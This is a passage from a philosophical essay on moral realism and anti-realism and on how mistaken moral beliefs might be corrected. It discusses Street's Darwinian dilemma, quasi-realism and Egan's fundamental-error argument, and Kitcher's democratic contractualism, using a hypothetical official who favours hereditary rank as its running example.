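This is still a useful kind of realism for a pluralist, because it gives a reason to spread power among groups. The more groups have the means to make trouble, the fewer injustices will go unnoticed. It is less clear whether this is realism in the full sense. Sharon Street, whose argument against realism comes next, classed Railton's account of a person's good as anti-realist because it depends on what that person would want. If Ann changed so much that even a fully informed Ann would no longer want a long life for herself, a long life would stop being part of her good.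 Railton would say that a fact about Ann had changed, much as her weight might. Both descriptions are fair, because his standard depends on what people are like but not on anyone's opinion of it.

### What caused our moral beliefs

Non-naturalists such as Thomas Nagel and Ronald Dworkin want a standard that is more independent than this. If they are right, an injustice may still make people miserable, but its being unjust plays no part in causing the misery. Many non-naturalists think that people discover moral truths through intuition and reasoning. They hold that some claims are evident to anyone who understands them and considers them without bias, and that others follow by argument. This method has an advantage over Railton's mechanism because it does not require anyone to protest. A careful thinker may realise that people born two hundred years from now matter, although those people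 cannot yet protest. But someone who believes in social rank may find it just as evident that the well-born should govern. If moral facts cause nothing, they caused neither conviction, so we need another explanation for both.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued that natural selection strongly shaped our evaluative judgements. Creatures that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. Across times and cultures, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, to care more for their own children than for strangers, and to return favours. Street thought that selection influenced our judgements indirectly. It gave us and other animals unreflective tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and in humans these tendencies shape considered judgements alongside culture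 and argument. If we had evolved as lions did, men might feel that they ought to kill children whom other men had fathered, and our considered morality would be very different too. Street admitted that the evolutionary details were speculative, and her argument assumed that they were roughly right.

Realists then have to say whether natural selection was related to the independent moral truths. If they say it wasn't, Street argued, our position is like that of someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck, and since there are vastly many possible moral views, most of ours are probably wrong. A realist may reply that reflection on our values has guided us for thousands of years. Street answered that we can reflect on some values only by relying on others, so if selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones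 we use for checking. On this view, the whole species could be like the official whose beliefs are coherent but wrong.

Realists may instead claim that selection tracked moral truth, meaning that it would have given us different beliefs had the truth been different, or that it reliably leads to the truth from different starting points. Derek Parfit suggested that just as giraffes evolved long necks, we may have evolved an ability to respond to reasons. Street treated this as a scientific hypothesis and thought it worse than the hypothesis that moral judgements helped our ancestors by making them act in useful ways, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the thought was true.

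This rival explanation is simpler, since it needs no moral truths. It is also clearer, because it doesn't have to explain how noticing moral facts would help a creature survive. If those facts cause nothing, missing them can't harm anyone in the way that failing to notice a fire can. Finally, it explains more. Selection easily accounts for people's deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, but a realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can't say that we have it because it reflects a moral truth.

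Street concluded that we should give up realism, and she held that moral truth depends on our own values. She argued that her objection also applies to naturalists who identify moral facts with natural ones, if they hold that the right identification is independent of our attitudes, because they rely on the same inherited judgements to work out which natural facts are the moral ones.

If realism is true and Street is right about the rest, pluralists have a problem as well. Neighbours with a different upbringing can expose a prejudice that one community has taught its children, but not so easily one that all human beings have inherited. Still, Street herself noted that more and more people reject the inherited idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment. She would say that they rejected it by relying on other inherited values, while a realist would say that some of them had seen the truth.

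### Replies to Street

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the claim that selection tracked moral truth by arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. A naturalist might support the claim by saying that people who could tell fair dealing from unfair dealing would have cooperated better and left more descendants. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser have argued along these lines that moral facts are largely facts about cooperation, and that moral thinking evolved partly to keep track of them. On this account, selection would have tracked moral facts mainly in dealings with people who could cooperate in return, so it does little for those whom Railton's mechanism also misses.

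According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, a common response is that Street's argument proves too much. If it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it seems absurd that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street thought her argument probably did extend this far. If so, ethics and astronomy are more alike than they seem, but they still differ in an important way, because starlight left its marks on the plates in 1919 even if our attitudes determine whether those marks were a reason to believe Einstein.

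Other realists appeal to pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street replied that if pain is by definition a sensation that the sufferer wants to stop, then its badness depends on the sufferer's attitude. If pain isn't defined that way, realists must say that a patient who has come to enjoy the sensation after taking a drug still has a reason to stop it. Critics answer that Nagel and Parfit claimed only that the badness of pain is independent of what anyone judges, not of how it feels to the sufferer. This seems right, but it doesn't help the realist much. Street was discussing whether pain is bad for the person who has it, and the Parisian crowd could have agreed that the fire was bad for the cat. Their mistake, if they made one, was to think that this gave them no reason to put the fire out.

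In reply, realists have relied most on a third-factor explanation, in which moral truths need not cause our moral beliefs because some third thing explains both. A barometer reading doesn't cause a storm, but the two go together because falling air pressure causes both. Similarly, an injury to a child threatens the parents' chance of descendants, so selection made parents hate it. The injury also makes hurting the child wrong. It is therefore no coincidence that the parents' moral belief matches the truth.

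Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, uses a similar idea against debunking arguments, which claim that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. In an example he takes from Richard Joyce, you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that produces this belief. You would have to stop trusting the belief, since the pill would have produced it even if Napoleon had won. Sinclair argues that moral beliefs need not be like this. He judges that Jones's act of torture is wrong because it causes agony, and the agony is also what makes it wrong. If the act had not been wrong, it would not have caused agony, and he would not have judged it wrong.

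He admits that there is something unsettling about this, because it assumes that the torture is wrong. His defence is that the debunker has the burden of proof, and that we may assume a moral truth to test whether an evolutionary explanation makes our beliefs insensitive to it. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid this difficulty by considering both the possibility that pain is usually bad and the possibility that it is not. If pain is usually bad, then selection pushed us towards a truth by making us dislike it. If it is not, then many of our values are mistaken, and a realist should say so. He concludes that Street gives realists no new reason to worry in either case.

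These replies may show that people with true moral beliefs can hold them reasonably, but they do little for people with false ones. Imagine lions that could do philosophy and thought it right to kill another male's cubs. They could say that selection made them approve of the killing because it leaves more room for their own offspring, and that this also makes it right. Their explanation would be as coherent as ours. If realism is true, one of the two species has made a serious moral mistake, and it could not discover this from its third-factor explanation.

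### Whether realists should expect agreement

Some moral realists have accepted that if there are moral facts, rational people who knew all the other facts would come to agree about them. Anti-realists have turned this assumption against them by pointing to moral disagreements that look as if they would survive any amount of evidence and argument. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls the assumption the Convergence Thesis and cites Sarah McGrath as a philosopher who denies it. McGrath argues that realists are committed only to trivial claims about agreement. People who know all the facts, including the moral ones, will of course agree about them, but realism doesn't imply that people who know only the other facts will find the moral ones. Similarly, scholars who knew every surviving line of early Greek poetry might still disagree about whether one poet composed the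 *Iliad*, although there is a fact about that.

I think this defence works for realism, but it has a price for the error-correction argument.

If moral facts could exist while the most careful and best-informed people disagreed about them forever, open debate would not be a reliable way to find them.

Lasting disagreement also raises the question of whether the two sides mean the same thing. If the official who calls the privileges of the well-born just and the candidate who calls them unjust mean different things by "just", both could be right. *Normative realism* examines whether realists can explain how such people refer to the same property without supposing that they would agree under ideal conditions. If realists can't, they have to suppose that such people would agree after all.

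### Agreement without evidence

Realists have also argued from agreement to truth. Michael Smith pointed out that moral argument has helped end entrenched disagreements, and thought the best explanation was that people had converged on moral truths. Michael Huemer argues similarly from the spread of liberal values. Hassan accepts this history for the sake of argument and asks what else could have produced the agreement.

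He finds many candidates. Audiences give way to eloquent or good-looking speakers, and in one experiment young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer from an attractive woman. People also dislike disagreeing with everyone else. In experiments that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, people watched a point of light in a dark room and judged how far it moved. The light was not moving, and their answers differed widely at first but converged when they had to give them in front of each other. Rulers can also reward or punish people into sharing their norms, as when early Islamic states taxed non-Muslims, and later generations grow up with those norms. And sometimes people need a common rule and don't much mind which, just as a football team needs shirts of one colour.

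A realist may say that such accidents can't explain why so many societies have changed in the same direction. Hassan answers that a history of people's needs and feelings might explain it. Nietzsche, for example, thought that the weak came to value equality because it protected them from the strong and gave them a kind of revenge. If so, we should expect equality to spread wherever a few people rule many, even without moral facts to guide it. This is close to Railton's account, in which neglected people press for equal treatment and eventually get some of it. Railton could call the result learning because he took rightness to consist in equal consideration. We couldn't tell from the history alone whether he or Nietzsche was right.

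Hassan says that the mere possibility of such explanations undermines Smith's inference. That is too strong, since agreement among physicists has other possible explanations too. But his more modest demand is reasonable. Because conformity and coercion do change people's moral views, realists have to show from the historical record that argument had more influence, and that people accepted the arguments because they were good. He applies this demand only to ordinary moral opinion and leaves aside agreement among moral philosophers.

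He also thinks that fear of dissent can't explain much agreement in science, where people set out to overturn accepted views. But scientists can also defer to accepted results. The physicist Richard Feynman described what happened after Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge and got a slightly low figure. Later researchers got values a little above his, then a little above those, because they distrusted any result far from the accepted one. They eventually reached the right value because their experiments kept showing that the accepted one was too low. Among possible moral signals, the discontent of neglected people comes closest to such consistent evidence, and it too weakens when they can't express it.

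### What the official could find out

Suppose the official is wrong about rank. If Railton is right about what his mistake consists in, the low-born can make him feel its effects by petitioning, leaving for another province or rioting, and he may give way simply because he wants a quiet life. The change could well last, since low-born men who hold good posts have the money and connections to defend them. But the well-born have kept their privileges until now for the same reason, so money and connections can protect a mistake as easily as a correction.

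If non-naturalists are right, someone with a mistaken moral rule has to see the truth for himself, perhaps when asked whether he would accept the rule if he had been a foundling. The question may make him uneasy, but an insight into a moral fact and an inherited sympathy for abandoned children would feel the same to him. If he changes his mind and writes down his reasons, his successors can keep them, along with any mistakes they contain.

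On both views, he and everyone else in the province could be wrong all their lives without finding out. Realism allows for mistakes that nobody would ever recognise. Whether a divided province would discover the mistake sooner than a united one depends on whether protest, argument or anything else responds to the moral facts, and the existence of those facts doesn't settle that.

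## Correction if values depend on the people who hold them

Anti-realists don't have to explain how the official could detect independent moral facts, because they deny that there are any. But they still have to explain what his belief in rank could fail to match. Some think every moral belief fails equally, while others think he could be wrong about a good deal.

### If every moral claim is false

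Error theorists agree with realists that people who make moral claims are trying to describe moral facts. They think these claims are false because there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie gave this view its best-known defence in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977).

On this view the official is mistaken in thinking that a society with clear ranks is better in itself, but his successor is just as mistaken in thinking that everyone deserves an equal chance. Suppose a man who believes in astrology learns that he was born a day later than he thought, and starts reading the horoscope for the next star sign. He has corrected his date of birth, but the new horoscope is no truer than the old one. Similarly, an error theorist can say that the province has corrected its mistake about the abilities of the low-born, and even that it was right to stop believing that rank is good. But if it now believes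 that equality is good, it has replaced one false moral belief with another, though the error theorist may much prefer the new one and campaign for it.

The only complete correction would be to stop holding moral beliefs, and error theorists disagree about whether anyone should. Some would abolish moral talk, some would keep it as a useful fiction, and some would let people keep their moral beliefs. *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists* (2015) defends a fourth policy, replacing moral beliefs with attitudes that are neither true nor false. People could still reason and disagree without being in error. But attitudes that can't be in error can't be corrected either, unless they can go wrong in some other way.

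### Mistakes about one's own attitudes

Simple subjectivists think that when you call something wrong, you are saying that you disapprove of it. You can be mistaken about this. The official might notice that he is secretly pleased whenever a low-born candidate gets a post, and realise that he never cared about rank as much as he said. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor gives a common objection. Evidence about your own attitudes could come from a psychoanalyst or a brain scan, but nobody would consult either to find out whether stealing is wrong. The theory also turns most moral disputes into misunderstandings. In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) imagines two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end. If each is only describing his own attitude, both are right, and it is hard to see what they were arguing about. A subjectivist also cannot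 treat a change of heart as a correction, because if the official truly approved of rank last year and truly disapproves of it now, he was right both times.

Relativists hold that a moral claim is true if it fits the code of the speaker's society, which allows for more mistakes. Suppose the province reveres an old charter that promises public posts to the ablest candidates. The official has been breaking his own society's code by choosing the well-born, and anyone who shows him the charter is correcting a real mistake. Relativism runs into trouble if the charter itself reserves the posts for the well-born, because someone who calls this unjust is then wrong for as long as most people support the charter and becomes right once they change their minds. A relativist can answer that most societies contain several groups with their own codes, so the critic may be right by the code of one of them.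 But then the province as a whole has nothing to be wrong about, since the low-born are right by one code and the well-born by another.

### Why an improved self should have authority

Many anti-realists therefore appeal to idealisation, treating as authoritative the values a person would hold under improved conditions. Railton's dehydrated traveller was wrong to want milk because, if he had known more, he would not have wanted his actual self to drink it. Idealised subjectivists extend this to values in general. The official is wrong about rank if he would stop valuing it once he knew the relevant facts, had removed contradictions from his beliefs and had vividly imagined being passed over. He could be wrong in this way without suspecting it, as he could if realism were true.

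In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked why those conditions should matter. Normally we want good conditions for judging something because they make our judgments more accurate. A man who wants to know the time puts on his glasses before he looks at the clock, because the time does not depend on how the clock looks to him. A realist can recommend information and calm reflection for the same reason. The idealised subjectivist can't, because he thinks there is no independent fact about value to see more clearly. He may reply that his theory would have absurd results without these conditions. In an example of Bernard Williams's, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol, and we do not want to say that drinking it would be good for him. Enoch thought that adding a condition just to avoid such results would be ad hoc.

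David Sobel replied in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) that subjectivists have their own reason to correct people's false beliefs about their options. They think that value depends on what people favour, and someone with false beliefs about an option has not yet formed an attitude to the option as it is. The man with the glass wants gin, and telling him it contains petrol helps us find out what his own concerns favour. This does not assume that anything is good independently of him.

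This seems a good defence of adding information, but a weaker one of the other improvements. If the official has been picturing contented villagers and a kindly lord, he has no settled view of rank as it works in his province, and the facts would give him one. But he could have a complete and vivid picture of what low-born candidates suffer and still feel little sympathy for them. A subjectivist who adds sympathy to the list would have to explain why he didn't add pride in one's ancestors instead, and it is hard to see how he could do that without taking a side on the question of rank. A shorter list is easier to defend, but he will find fewer errors with it.

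On Street's constructivism, what counts as an improvement in a person's values depends largely on that person's own values. Roughly, she holds that you have a reason to do something if this follows from your evaluative judgements and the non-evaluative facts. Some requirements apply to everyone, because a person who sees no reason at all to take the necessary means to an end does not really value that end. So if the official values peace above everything else, knows that the closed posts cause the riots, and still denies that he has any reason to open them, he is mistaken whatever anyone else thinks. Beyond such requirements, he can be shown to be wrong only by appeal to his other values.

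The drawback of this view is that someone with monstrous values makes no mistake if those values are consistent enough. Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who aims solely to maximise the suffering of others. Street accepted that such a person would have reason to act on his values, though she thought anyone who really fitted the description would be far stranger than we tend to imagine. The drawback would matter little in practice if everyone would arrive at the same values after enough reflection, but she saw no guarantee of that.

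### How an expressivist can doubt himself

Expressivists hold that calling something wrong expresses your disapproval rather than describing it. If you want the cat to be on the mat and it isn't, you haven't made a mistake, as you would have if you believed it was there. So it is not obvious how a moral judgement could be a mistake. Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer accepted that "stealing is wrong" is neither true nor false.

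The British philosopher Simon Blackburn developed quasi-realism to show that expressivists are entitled to talk about moral truth and error as other people do. According to quasi-realists, if you say that stealing is wrong and then add that this is true, you just express your disapproval of stealing again. You can also say that stealing would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, because you disapprove of stealing in that situation too. An expressivist who disapproves of hereditary rank can therefore say that the official is mistaken, and that he would still be mistaken if the whole province agreed with him.

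But as Gamester points out in *Fallibility without Facts* (2021), this only lets you call people mistaken when you disagree with them, and you also need to be able to think that you might be wrong yourself. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn says he admires qualities such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to suppose that this couldn't happen to him. So when he worries that his opinion is mistaken, he is worrying that he would give it up if he had more of these qualities. He checks some of his values by relying on others, as sailors repairing their boat at sea stand on some planks while they inspect the rest.

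In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) explains how far such doubt can go by imagining a hall full of possible observers. You think the 2003 invasion of Iraq was wrong, but you would trust the judgement of Irene, who is better informed and more sensitive than you. Irene may see room for improvement in herself and trust Jon, who may in turn trust Karen. If the chain ends with Edna, who sees no way to improve, then wondering whether you are wrong about Iraq means wondering whether Edna would disagree with you. If the chain goes on forever, what matters is whether the verdict eventually stops changing. If it runs in a circle, you could rely on whatever everyone in the circle agreed about.

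This is a substantial account of moral error. The official's opinion could differ from that of his own Edna, and he could discover this by learning new facts or noticing a contradiction he had missed. But other people may reach a different Edna, and philosophers have argued most about what an expressivist should say in that case.

### Egan's argument about fundamental error

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, granted that Blackburn could explain many of our worries about being wrong, but not all of them. He called a belief stable if it would survive every change that the believer would endorse as an improvement. A fundamental moral error is a stable moral belief that is mistaken. (This is different from a mistake about a fundamental principle, which the believer may well be able to discover.) His argument, slightly expanded, goes like this:

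1. Other people can make fundamental moral errors. Caligula may be so consistent in his cruelty that nothing he would count as an improvement would change his mind, and he would still be wrong about torture.
2. On Blackburn's account, your own moral belief is mistaken only if some improving change would lead you to give it up.
3. If your belief is stable, no improving change would lead you to give it up.
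4. So your stable moral beliefs can't be mistaken, and you know this before you have examined any of them.
5. So you have a guarantee against a kind of error that other people can make.
6. But nobody has a guarantee like this that other people lack.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, and Egan blamed the quasi-realist. An expressivist has no trouble with step 1, because he can reject Caligula's idea of improvement along with the rest of Caligula's outlook. But he can't judge his own idea of improvement from outside it, since whatever he judged to be better would become part of it.

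Whether a belief counts as stable depends on which standards the believer uses to judge the changes. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, noted that the believer could use the standards he has now, those he would have at the end of the series, or those he would have at each stage. Ridge chose the last, because only then does the believer have no rational way out of his belief. The choice also affects how much a pluralist can hope for. The official may now think it a waste of time to listen to the low-born, but agree that he ought to read his predecessors' records. From these he might learn that they misjudged many people they never met, and then he might want to listen. No improvement he can see by his present standards would include those conversations, but he could still come to have them if he judged each change by the standards he would have at that stage. In a divided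 province, he has more first steps available to him.

### Blackburn's reply and Köhler's restatement

Blackburn (2009), in *Truth and a Priori Possibility*, replied that Egan had used "improving change" in two senses. Egan defined stability in terms of changes that the believer would regard as improvements, but to state Blackburn's view he needed changes that really are improvements. Blackburn accepted that a belief is true if no real improvement would undermine it. He denied that a belief is true if it would survive everything the believer could recognise as an improvement, because the believer may be bad at recognising improvements. If the official thinks that any increase in his sympathy would be a weakness, his belief in rank might be stable for that reason. Any of us can fear that we have a similar defect.

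Ridge grants that Egan slipped between the two senses, and that his argument fails as stated. But it is hard to define a real improvement without making Blackburn's account circular. Beddor reports that, for Blackburn, a false belief can always be improved by replacing it with the truth. So a belief that survives every improvement is true. But then the worry that your belief would not survive improvement includes the worry that it is false, which is the worry Blackburn set out to explain.

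"What Is the Problem with Fundamental Moral Error?" (Sebastian Köhler, 2015) raises a different objection. Quasi-realists promise to explain moral sentences by describing the state of mind a speaker expresses with them, so they have to describe the state of mind of someone who thinks, "My belief is stable, but it might be mistaken." This is easy for a belief of Caligula's, because you can think that it would survive whatever he counts as improvement but might not survive the kind of improvement you approve of. For your own belief, the two kinds of improvement are the same, so you would have to think both that it will survive all the changes you approve of and that it might not. Köhler concluded that Blackburn's distinction had not removed the asymmetry between you and other people.

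### Ridge's wider account of doubt

Ridge answered that these two thoughts are consistent, because one concerns what would happen and the other what could. He is confident that if he dropped his pen, it would fall to the floor, but he admits that it might not, because he isn't completely certain that a fairy won't hold it up. He is also confident that his belief that pleasure is sometimes good as an end would survive any improvement he would in fact make, and he expects that a moral saint would agree. But he can't rule out that some consideration he hasn't imagined would, by his own standards, allow him to give the belief up. Since he can doubt even his stable beliefs in this way, he has no special guarantee about them.

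Egan's defender could reply by making the definition stricter. Ridge calls a belief hyper-stable if no possible series of improvements, however unlikely, could overturn it. He admits that an expressivist can't regard a belief of his own as hyper-stable and also think that it might be mistaken. But he thinks that nobody should regard a moral belief as hyper-stable, apart from obvious tautologies. Serious philosophers have argued that nothing is good at all, and he thinks he has to give their arguments some weight. Someone certain that nothing could ever change his mind is already smug, so his being smug as an expressivist is no objection to expressivism.

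Ridge's answer depends on the idea that people can be more or less confident of a moral claim, which is hard to explain if moral judgements are attitudes. As Michael Smith pointed out, you can be fairly sure that eating meat is very wrong, or very sure that it is slightly wrong. If a moral judgement is just disapproval, and disapproval varies only in strength, that strength can't represent both how wrong you think something is and how sure you are. Beddor tries to explain both. On a simplified version of his account, how wrong you think eating meat is depends on how severely you would blame people for it, and how sure you are depends on how strongly you approve of blaming them. On this account, someone who adds "but I might be mistaken" is expressing less than complete confidence, just as she would be about the weather. She can also think that her belief might be mistaken even if it survived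 every improvement.

These proposals explain much about humility but less about correction. A forecast of rain is wrong if no rain falls, whatever the forecaster's state of mind when she made it. Beddor explains what people express when they admit that a moral judgement might be wrong, but that state of mind can be coherent even if nothing would show the judgement to be wrong.

### Accepting the limit

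Bex-Priestley thinks Egan was right about expressivism but wrong to see this as a defect. Ridge's answer covers beliefs that someone is certain are stable, but a belief might be stable without the person knowing it. Bex-Priestley argues that an expressivist has to accept that if a moral judgement of his is stable, it is true. To deny this, he would have to think that the judgement might not survive the changes he approves of, even though it would survive every change he counts as an improvement. A realist can easily deny that a stable judgement must be true, because he thinks his beliefs and his standards might both be cut off from the moral facts.

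An expressivist could remove the asymmetry between himself and others by denying that anyone's stable beliefs are false. He might hope that everybody would eventually reach the same Edna, or he might say that Caligula speaks truly for himself. Bex-Priestley can't bring himself to say that about Caligula, and he finds it plausible that there could be people who would never come round. He prefers to accept the asymmetry: he is guaranteed to be able to correct his own mistakes, but he has to find out from experience whether other people can correct theirs.

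He considers this harmless because it changes so little. He can still doubt each of his moral judgements, and he thinks that many people are better at moral inquiry than he is and could teach him something. He has never met anyone he believes is beyond correction. The only thing he can't coherently think is that his own false judgements are incapable of correction, and he sees no reason to want to think that. He even counts this as an advantage, because an expressivist, unlike a realist, need not worry that the moral truth is entirely beyond him.

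This is a fair defence of expressivism as an account of how people think, but it is not much of a guarantee. Caligula could become an expressivist, read the same article and conclude that his own stable beliefs are true. Neither of them has learned anything about how likely he is to improve. Each knows only that he can't describe his own outlook as hopeless while he still holds it, which would be true however bad it was.

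Other expressivists have tried to avoid the asymmetry. Gamester holds that when reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it is indeterminate which is correct, so you have no privilege over someone who disagrees with you. Lenman doubts that the possibility of such disagreement matters much outside philosophy. He treats smugness as a vice of conversation, the opposite extreme from having no confidence in one's convictions, and thinks people avoid it if they don't demand more openness from others than they are prepared to show themselves. People who are close enough to argue with each other usually agree about a great deal, and can seldom know that their disagreement is fundamental. Lenman thinks we have little use for the word "wrong" when we talk about imaginary aliens whose morality has nothing in common with ours, though we might find their behaviour horrible, much as we find earthquakes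 horrible.

His view depends on not claiming too much independence for moral truth. Street argued that if quasi-realists succeed in talking about moral truths that are independent of us, they will face her Darwinian argument just as realists do. Gibbard answered that they need only a modest kind of objectivity. They can have standards for deciding which moral judgements to trust without treating those judgements as signs of separate facts. Lenman agrees, and concludes that we should fear being isolated from each other, unable to accept any common arrangement for living together, rather than being isolated from the moral truth.

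Steve Daskal argued that Gibbard can't allow for certain innocent mistakes, including those that come from a person's mental constitution. *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (Kurth 2014) examines this objection. Someone born without any capacity for pity might be an example. He could be well informed and consistent, yet unaware that he lacked anything.

### Two officials after the same petition

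Suppose our official has a colleague in the next district who also believes in rank. Both have seen the examination results, so neither still thinks the low-born are less capable. Rejected candidates bring both officials the same petition, describing years of study and the shame of going home without a post. Both read it carefully, and someone asks each of them the question about the foundling.

The first official has always admired people who can imagine how others feel. He is ashamed that he had never imagined what a rejection was like. He also realises that he would have complained bitterly if he had been passed over himself. He opens his posts to everyone, and the longer he thinks about the decision, the surer he becomes.

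His colleague admires self-command and loyalty to one's ancestors. He too had never imagined what a rejection was like, and the petition moves him. But it also reminds him that he has sometimes given a post to a clever low-born candidate out of pity, while telling himself that he was upholding the old order. He concludes that he has been inconsistent. He thinks that if he had turned out to be a foundling, it would have been his duty to step aside. He stops making exceptions, and he too becomes surer the longer he thinks about it.

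Each man has lost a false belief about ability, learned something about the people he governs and removed a contradiction from his outlook. If their new views would survive further reflection, Street's constructivism implies that neither is making a mistake, and an idealised subjectivist would say that both have corrected one. An expressivist who dislikes hereditary rank, however, can sincerely say from his own values that the first official has improved and that his colleague has become worse, and the colleague can say the reverse from his.

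Much of the error-correction argument therefore still holds if values depend on the people who hold them. Both men were wrong about something by their own standards, and neither would have found out if nobody had been free to complain. In one respect they are better placed than they would be under realism, because their judgments have to match their own considered views, and contradictions, new facts and second thoughts are evidence of what those views are. They still need critics with a different upbringing, who won't share their blind spots. But the petition could make each of them better by his own standards and leave them disagreeing more than before.

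Criticism is also unlikely to change some moral beliefs. Chamberlain, in *Moral realism, quasi‐realism and moral steadfastness*, argues that we rightly refuse to doubt some obvious moral claims even when we think that many people reject them, and that quasi-realists can justify this better than realists can. Astronomers who learned that half of their colleagues had read the same plates differently would check them again. If you learned that half the world approves of torturing children, you would not feel that you had to reconsider your view. This steadfastness is reassuring when the belief is that torture is wrong, but someone else may find it equally obvious that people should honour their ancestors by keeping their place, and refuse to doubt that too.

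The first official could still try to change what his colleague admires. He might invite him to stay for a year and work beside his low-born clerks, hoping he will come to care more about sympathy than self-command. If this works, the colleague will be grateful and see his old view as a mistake, though by the standards he arrived with, he will only have gone soft. If instead the first official visits his colleague and comes home despising his own soft heart, he will be equally sure that he has changed for the better.

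## Correction as problem-solving without a final standard

Each of the two officials thinks that he has improved and that the other has become worse. If values depend on the people who hold them, anyone who judges between the officials has to start from his own values. Pragmatists suggest looking at the trouble that led to each change. Low-born candidates resented the closed posts, and one official did something about it. If he solved a real problem in the right way, perhaps his change was a correction, even if there is no moral truth for it to match and nobody knows what the best society would be like.

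The philosopher Philip Kitcher has developed this idea in most detail. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he argued that ethics began as a remedy for limited sympathy. Early humans sympathised with each other enough to live in groups, but not enough to avoid constant trouble over sharing and violence. He called this the "ur-problem", the first that ethics had to solve. Our ancestors dealt with it by agreeing on rules and ways of enforcing them, so he describes ethics as a social technology. Like other technologies, it had faults, and repairing them produced new problems. For instance, a band that makes its hunters share their meat needs someone to divide it, and may then need a rule against dividers who favour their relatives.

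In *A method for moral progress* (2022), Kitcher describes moral progress as progress from something rather than progress to something, because people overcome the problems of their present situation without heading for a final goal. His main examples are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and growing acceptance of same-sex love. He wants a method that would make such changes less bloody and less dependent on luck. He rejects the view that people make moral progress by discovering truths that exist independently of them. He holds that a moral judgement is true if it stays stable in the long run while people keep inquiring in the right way, so moral truth results from progress.

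### The ideal conversation

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher called this method "democratic contractualism" and set it out in eleven principles. Kellogg's (2022) review of the book lists them in full. An inquiry starts when some people resent that the accepted morality permits something, which raises a possible problem. The problem is urgent if well-informed members of the group, who represent its different perspectives and are disposed to sympathise with the complaint, would agree that it needs attention. People should then look for a solution that an ideal conversation would endorse, and Kitcher sets three conditions for such a conversation.

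The first condition is that it must represent the perspectives of everyone with a stake in the matter. In the province, that means the low-born candidates, the well-born who stand to lose their privileges, and the villagers who have to live under whoever gets the posts. People don't have to be present to be represented. Julia Hermann reports in *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, on the blog Justice Everywhere, that Kitcher wants conversations about climate change to include the perspective of future generations. This could help people who can't make trouble for anyone, whom Railton's mechanism tends to miss. But someone has to speak for future generations, and they can't correct that person's mistakes.

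Under the second condition, information, participants may consider a proposal only if both it and the judgements they offer to support it are consistent with the best information available. This corrects the official's mistake about ability but leaves his belief in rank unchanged.

Kitcher's last condition, mutual engagement, is meant to deal with that belief. Participants have to sympathise with each other and treat each other as equals, so a landowner must care how it feels to go home without a post, and the candidates must care what he would lose. This is a lot to ask of him. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, points to a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. If the landowner takes part while despising the low-born, the participants aren't mutually engaged, and if he stays away, the others lose a perspective they need.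 Someone kinder could speak for him, but would probably defend a milder view.

For Kitcher, a solution is justified if an ideal conversation would endorse the change, and a change is progressive if people would retain it through an endless series of such solutions. An actual assembly can therefore be wrong, either because it falls short of the ideal conditions or because later and better conversations would reverse its decision. In the four-part test, resentment is the signal, the conversation is the response, and the standard is what people would go on endorsing. Retention in the eclipse case meant publishing a result that was already right or wrong, but for Kitcher a result is right partly because people would retain it.

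Critics of the book pointed out that reform has seldom come about through conversation. Kellogg quotes one who thinks that much moral progress has happened because dominated people eventually seized some power. Suffragists, for example, didn't wait for men to invite them to a discussion. Kitcher can accept this, since he thinks leaving them out of the discussion was itself an error, and his test is whether an ideal conversation would have endorsed the change. But nobody held that conversation, so a historian has to guess how it would have ended, and his own values are likely to influence the guess.

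Kellogg thinks Kitcher underestimates conflict. Preferences rest on habits, which seldom change through talk alone but do change over a long struggle. In his example, a court convicted the American doctor Jack Kevorkian of homicide in 1999 for his part in a patient's death. Until then, the two sides had argued in the abstract about whether such deaths were suicide or homicide. Afterwards people began to consider other questions, and many places now allow assisted dying under special conditions. This seems a fair description of how a public dispute can calm down, but a dispute can also calm down because people have settled on a mistake.

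### When nobody complains

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) takes Kitcher's method as a test case for the idea that a change can be moral progress solely because of how people arrived at it. John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result. If the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, he will cut it equally, so the procedure guarantees a result that we could have recognised as fair without it. A criminal trial also aims at a result that we can define independently, the conviction of the guilty, but sometimes misses it. A fair lottery has no independently correct winner, and whoever wins is entitled to the prize simply because the draw was fair. The paper treats Kitcher's ideal conversation as a procedure of this last kind, which Rawls called pure.

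The difficulty is what Kitcher calls false consciousness. Suppose every low-born family in the province teaches its children that public posts are not for people like them. The children believe it, and nobody petitions. Without resentment there is no problem to solve, so the ideal conversation never begins. To address this, one of Kitcher's principles requires societies to review such restrictions from time to time even when nobody has challenged them.

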